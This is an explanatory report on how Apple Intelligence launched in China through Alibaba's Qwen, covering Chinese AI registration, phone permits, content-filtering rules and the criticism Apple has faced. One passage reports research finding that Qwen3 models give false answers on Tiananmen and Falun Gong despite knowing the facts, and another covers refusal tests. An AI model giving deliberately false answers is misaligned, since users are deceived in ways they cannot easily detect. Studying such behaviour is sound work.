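In February 2025, The Information reported that Apple had struggled to get Baidu's AI model to work on iPhones and was considering competitors, particularly Alibaba. Fortune also relays a report that Apple passed over DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, because it believed the start-up had too few people and too little experience. If so, Apple was judging suppliers on how well they could support a very large customer, as well as on the quality of their models.

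字母榜 reports that Apple also approached ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It says the talks with Baidu, DeepSeek and ByteDance failed over technical adaptation or regulatory compliance, but doesn't specify which problem applied to which company. It also dates the first contacts to early 2025, but Apple had already approached Baidu by then if the 2024 reports were correct.

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, confirmed the partnership on 13 February 2025 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said Apple had been "very selective" and had talked to several Chinese companies before choosing Alibaba (Semafor, *Apple to use Chinese giant Alibaba’s AI in iPhones*, 2025). He also said Apple required a local partner (Fan, *Alibaba teams up with Apple to roll out AI features for iPhones*, 2025). Tsai argued that such a partner could help Apple deal with Chinese regulation and adapt the AI to local users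 (Li, *Alibaba Chairman Confirms Partnership with Apple to Offer iPhone AI Features*, 2025).

Tsai's remarks do more to explain why Apple wanted a Chinese partner than why it chose Alibaba, since Baidu could also have helped with regulators and the Chinese language. Apple does not appear to have given its own reasons, and the accounts of why it rejected the other candidates come from unnamed sources.

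Tsai may also have encouraged the idea that Qwen runs the whole system when he said, "They want to use our AI to power their phones" (Taipei Times, 2025). Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 9.2% that day, so the company had good reason to present the deal as large.

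## Chinese approvals and the filtering of answers

Apple needed two approvals to offer Apple Intelligence on iPhones in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, registered the service in July 2026. In late September the industry ministry reissued the phones' permits, which now list Apple's service and two Alibaba models as three separate entries. The registration rules require companies to test and filter political content, so Apple's model and Qwen almost certainly both withhold or change some answers. Neither company has explained how the filtering on the iPhone works or who built it.

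### The July registration

The CAC's notice of 15 July, which 张 (2026) reproduced for the state broadcaster in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, consists of one sentence and a list published as a picture. The sentence announces the registration of seven services "on the phone side", meaning that the model runs on the device, and names only Apple's.

李 points out in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (2026) that earlier lists had no such category. The phone brands Apple, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and ZTE each have one of the seven entries. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) also describes them as the first models the regulator had cleared specifically for smartphones. Registration in general is much more common. The CAC had registered 988 generative AI services by the end of June, 120 of them in May and June, according to 网易数码's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告*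 (2026).

Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, Apple Technology Development, applied for the registration. The CAC completed it on 8 July, a week before the announcement, and the entry covers only Apple phones, according to 凤凰网's *国行iPhone 15 Pro及以上机型新增Apple智能和通义千问备案，支持机型与Apple智能吻合* (2026). A Mac has no mobile connection and probably doesn't need a phone permit, so the approval it lacks is more likely its own registration.

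China has several procedures with similar names, and it matters which one Apple went through. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes three:

- **Algorithm filing** (算法备案) covers online services that use recommendation algorithms, a category that includes generating content. The company submits a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety and a text for publication, among other documents.
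- **Model registration** (大模型备案) covers generative AI services offered to the public. The company applies to the provincial internet regulator, which passes the case up to the CAC, and the CAC publishes a number for each service it accepts.
- **Recording** (登记) is for services that call a model someone else has already registered, usually over the internet.

Apple went through model registration rather than recording, which is good evidence that the regulator regards the model on the iPhone as Apple's own service. Recording would have been the natural route if Apple Intelligence had only passed requests to Qwen. Apple could still have started from a small Qwen model, because a company running such a model on its own phones would not be calling Alibaba's service and would presumably need to register too.

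### What the phone permits list

Before a company can sell a phone that connects to China's mobile networks, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must issue a network access permit for that model. On 29 September the ministry replaced the permits for the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max and later iPhones, and the new permits included registration numbers for AI models. ifanr notes that the numbers are in the remarks column.

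| Entry on the permit | Registration number | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence (Apple智能) | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Apple |
| Tongyi Wanxiang (通义万象) | Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 | Alibaba |
| Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen (通义千问) | ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 | Alibaba |

People browsing the ministry's database noticed the change about two weeks later. According to 快科技, the iPhone Duo had received a trial approval on 2 September, before its new permit at the end of the month. The South China Morning Post reported the change on 14 October, and Wikitree's *아이폰 접속 허가에 알리바바 큐원 올랐다* (2026) relayed the story in Korean. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, as Daring Fireball points out, but 凤凰网 looked up the permits itself, so the account doesn't rely on the newspaper alone. 凤凰网 also found that the ministry had not updated the permits for the iPhone 15 and 15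 Plus, which can't run Apple Intelligence.

The permits support the division of work described in Apple's announcement. Apple's model has its own registration number, so it doesn't rely on Alibaba's registration. Alibaba's text and image models also have one each. Baidu may be missing from the permits because its image search doesn't generate anything.

China's algorithm rules require both the company that offers a service and the company that supplies its technology to file, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). The separate entries fit that approach. They may also affect who is held responsible for a banned answer. If Qwen gave one through Siri, the regulator could complain to Alibaba about its registered service, though it could still complain to Apple.

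The digits after each name look like dates. Qwen's would be 1 September 2023. Alibaba has released many generations of Qwen since then, so the number seems to cover a continuing service rather than one fixed model. This fits ifanr's report that Alibaba will keep updating the models behind the extension.

Apple's digits would give 16 June 2025. If the application entered the system on that date, the CAC took 387 days to complete the registration. The Information reported that Apple and Alibaba had already submitted materials for approval by February 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China* (2025). Neither Apple nor the regulator has explained why the approval took so long.

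The ministry probably did not test the AI models again. It added numbers that the CAC had issued, and TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) describes the result as permission for recent iPhones to support these models. The second step still mattered to Apple. On 15 October, Tim Cook said publicly that the company had approval, three months after the registration but only 16 days after the new permits.

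### The rules on content

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service must register if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilize people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. In practice this includes ordinary chatbots, since people use them to learn about and discuss public affairs.

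The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms national security or the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also ban violent or obscene output and harmful false information. The provider is legally responsible for what its model produces. A provider that finds illegal output must stop the model from producing it, correct the model (for example, by training it further) and report the matter to the authorities.

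"The country's image" is too vague to test directly. China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, turns the rules into something a company can measure. It has applied since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, including eight kinds of violation of socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, and various commercial and personal harms. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies that want a registration have good reason to follow it. Its main tests of a model's answers are these:

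| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

If 300 questions of each kind are sampled, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses all political questions. The permitted questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so the model must be able to discuss them in an approved way.

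The sample is large enough to catch a clearly weaker model, but not every borderline one. A model that refuses 97% of forbidden questions would pass this part about 98% of the time, and one that refuses 93% would pass about 10% of the time.

A model can also pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Testing therefore can't keep every banned sentence off a phone, and the rules call for filters as well. The standard describes a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and companies normally submit their keyword list and test questions when they apply for registration. Apple hasn't published its application, so this evidence is indirect, but it is hard to see how Apple could have registered a model without any filtering.

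These rules suit a chatbot better than some of what Apple's model does. When the iPhone summarizes a news alert about a protest, for example, the sensitive words come from the newspaper, not the model. The phone could summarize the alert normally, leave out part of it, or show the original without a summary. The standard's pass marks don't indicate which Apple chose.

### Labels on AI-made text and pictures

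Since 1 September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content. Some labels must be visible, such as a line of text on a picture. Others are hidden in the file's metadata and record that AI made the content and which company provided the service. One purpose is to make fakes easier to recognize. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) mentions a Beijing case in which an advertiser used AI to forge pictures of well-known people.

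The accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, requires visible labels on pictures to state that AI generated or synthesized the picture. The height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. On a square picture 1,024 pixels wide, the characters must be at least 52 pixels tall.

The provider has to add the labels, so presumably Apple would label Genmoji and Alibaba would label pictures made in Compose with Qwen. A label that size would be very noticeable on an emoji, and it isn't clear whether Genmoji need one. A visible label would also be awkward in an email drafted with Writing Tools. The rules let a provider leave it out at the user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. Neither ifanr nor APPSO reports seeing labels in the beta.

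### Does China ban foreign models?

News reports disagree about how strictly China requires foreign companies to work with a local AI partner. 9to5Mac wrote in July that the law only permits a partnership with a Chinese AI company, and iDrop News wrote in 2025 that the government requires one. Techlicious goes further, reporting that generative AI services must run on models and infrastructure built by locally licensed companies. ChannelNews mentions only "strict regulatory and data requirements" for foreign services. The journalist William Gallagher, quoted in *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (2026), says the rules are so complex that US firms "typically need to involve a local partner".

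Gallagher's version fits the evidence best. The interim measures don't reserve registration for Chinese developers, though they require foreign investment in generative AI to follow China's investment laws and let the CAC have services from abroad blocked for breaking the rules. The July list is stronger evidence because it includes both Apple and Samsung, according to MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026). Although Apple registered through a Chinese subsidiary, the model is Apple's own.

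InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в смартфоні iPhone* (2026) reports that Apple may be the first foreign company allowed to use its own AI model in China. Samsung appears in the same notice as Apple, so Apple was at best joint first to be registered.

The wording may cause part of the confusion. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* refers to "domestically approved models", which is accurate if it means models approved in China. Readers can easily misread the phrase as "domestic models", which would make Apple's registration seem impossible.

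It is much harder for a foreign company to offer a large model on a server in China than a small one on a phone. To replace Qwen in Siri, OpenAI would have to register ChatGPT, make it pass tests on socialist values, and arrange servers and telecom licences in a sector where China limits foreign ownership. It would also have to defend these steps in Washington. Apple avoided most of these problems by registering only a model that runs on the phone and leaving the cloud model to a company that already had its approvals.

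In November 2024, it was still uncertain whether Apple could get its own models approved or might have to rely on Chinese partners' models, according to *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The article cites Samik Chatterjee, a JP Morgan analyst, who thought the uncertainty could delay the launch until well into the second half of 2025 or later unless Apple worked with several Chinese partners. Apple eventually got its own model approved and also worked with Chinese partners, but the launch still slipped to the end of 2026.

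### Who filters the answers

A company can control a chatbot's answers by training the model to refuse certain questions or by filtering the questions or answers. Alibaba can do both for Qwen on its own servers, without changing the iPhone. For Apple's own model, a filter would have to run on the phone too, or the user's text would leave the device.

The claim that Alibaba filters Apple's model comes from a single Bloomberg report published in February 2025. According to BGR's summary, Alibaba would add a layer on top of Apple's on-device models to censor material the government objects to. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence is one step closer to launching in China* also mentions a report from that month, according to which Alibaba would be able to manipulate Apple Intelligence's output. This is probably the same report, so the two articles shouldn't count as separate evidence.

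MacDailyNews wrote on 2 December 2026, without giving a source, that devices sold in mainland China "download a local security mechanism for content filtering". The wording resembles messages in the iOS 27 beta code about a security mechanism from a local company, so MacDailyNews may have combined those messages with the older Bloomberg report.

Bloomberg's report is consistent with the beta code, though. If Alibaba supplied a filter that runs on the iPhone, it would be a layer on top of Apple's model, and Alibaba would not need to see what anyone writes. Delivering the filter as a download would also make sense, because the list of forbidden subjects changes with events and Apple wouldn't want to issue an iOS update each time. There probably is a filter on the phone, and Alibaba is the most likely supplier, but only one report names it, and that was published almost two years before the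 release.

Apple has confirmed none of this, and published accounts of its October announcement don't mention filtering. Neither ifanr nor APPSO reports asking anything political in its beta tests, so those tests don't help much either. A useful test would be to have Writing Tools summarize the same news articles on a mainland iPhone and an international one, with some articles about sensitive events and some about ordinary ones. If only the summaries of sensitive events differed, that would be good evidence of a filter in Apple's part of the system. If all the summaries differed, the cause might be that the two versions use different models.

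### How Chinese models answer political questions

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu have measured this for Chinese models outside the iPhone. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and the United States. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The study did not test Qwen, but Alibaba has to follow the same rules as Baidu and DeepSeek.

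*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The same models occasionally answered correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts and then been trained to withhold them. This matters for anyone using Qwen to look something up, because a false answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

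These results may not apply to Qwen inside Siri. Casademunt and colleagues tested open models, which anyone can download and run without Alibaba's servers. Such tests show how training affected the model, but they miss any separate filter that Alibaba applies to its online service. Qwen in Siri might therefore refuse more often than the open models, and so give fewer false answers.

Tests of the Qwen app would include Alibaba's filters, but the app may use a different model or instructions from the version of Qwen available through Siri. ifanr found the app's travel advice much better than the answer it got through Siri, so the two can differ greatly even on a harmless subject. Siri also selects which questions to offer to Qwen. If Apple blocked a question on the phone, Qwen would never receive it, and the user might not be able to tell which company had refused.

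Pan and Xu deliberately chose political questions, so a refusal rate of about a third doesn't mean that a third of everyday requests fail. A student writing about China in the 1980s could see refusals often, but someone who asks for recipes and help with emails may never see one.

### Criticism of Apple

Apple has faced criticism over Chinese censorship for years. When the July registration became public, a reader commented under MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* that it was amazing how far Apple would go in "doing whatever they ask", and thought this relevant to debates elsewhere. The objection is that once Apple has built a political filter for one government, others can ask for one too. The comment isn't evidence about the software.

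Research on an older Apple service gives the objection more weight. In 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined which words Apple refused to engrave on products such as iPads and AirPods. It found that Apple blocked more than a thousand terms for customers in mainland China. Many were political, and Apple also blocked some of those in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Citizen Lab argued that Apple was going beyond what the law required. Apple replied that it handles engraving requests according to local laws and customs.

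Apple's general position is that it must obey the law wherever it operates. In 2017, after Apple had removed apps from its Chinese store, Tim Cook said the company would rather not remove apps but will "follow the law wherever we do business". He also argued that customers are better off if Apple stays in a market. In 2024, when China ordered the removal of WhatsApp and Threads, Apple repeated that it must follow local laws "even when we disagree". It does not appear to have made a similar statement about filtering in Apple Intelligence.

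The legal argument is strong but limited. Apple can't offer a registered AI service in China without following the content rules, and Huawei, Xiaomi and the other companies on the July list must follow them too. If Apple had refused, people in China would have had one fewer AI service and still no uncensored one from Apple. But the law doesn't require Apple to offer Apple Intelligence in China at all, and the engraving research suggests that Apple may filter more than it must.

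How intrusive the filter is depends on which features it covers. Users can leave Qwen turned off, and they know when they are asking it something, so its refusals resemble those of any Chinese chatbot. Writing Tools works on people's own words in almost every app. Refusing to proofread a private letter because of its subject would be a more serious intrusion, even if the letter never left the phone.
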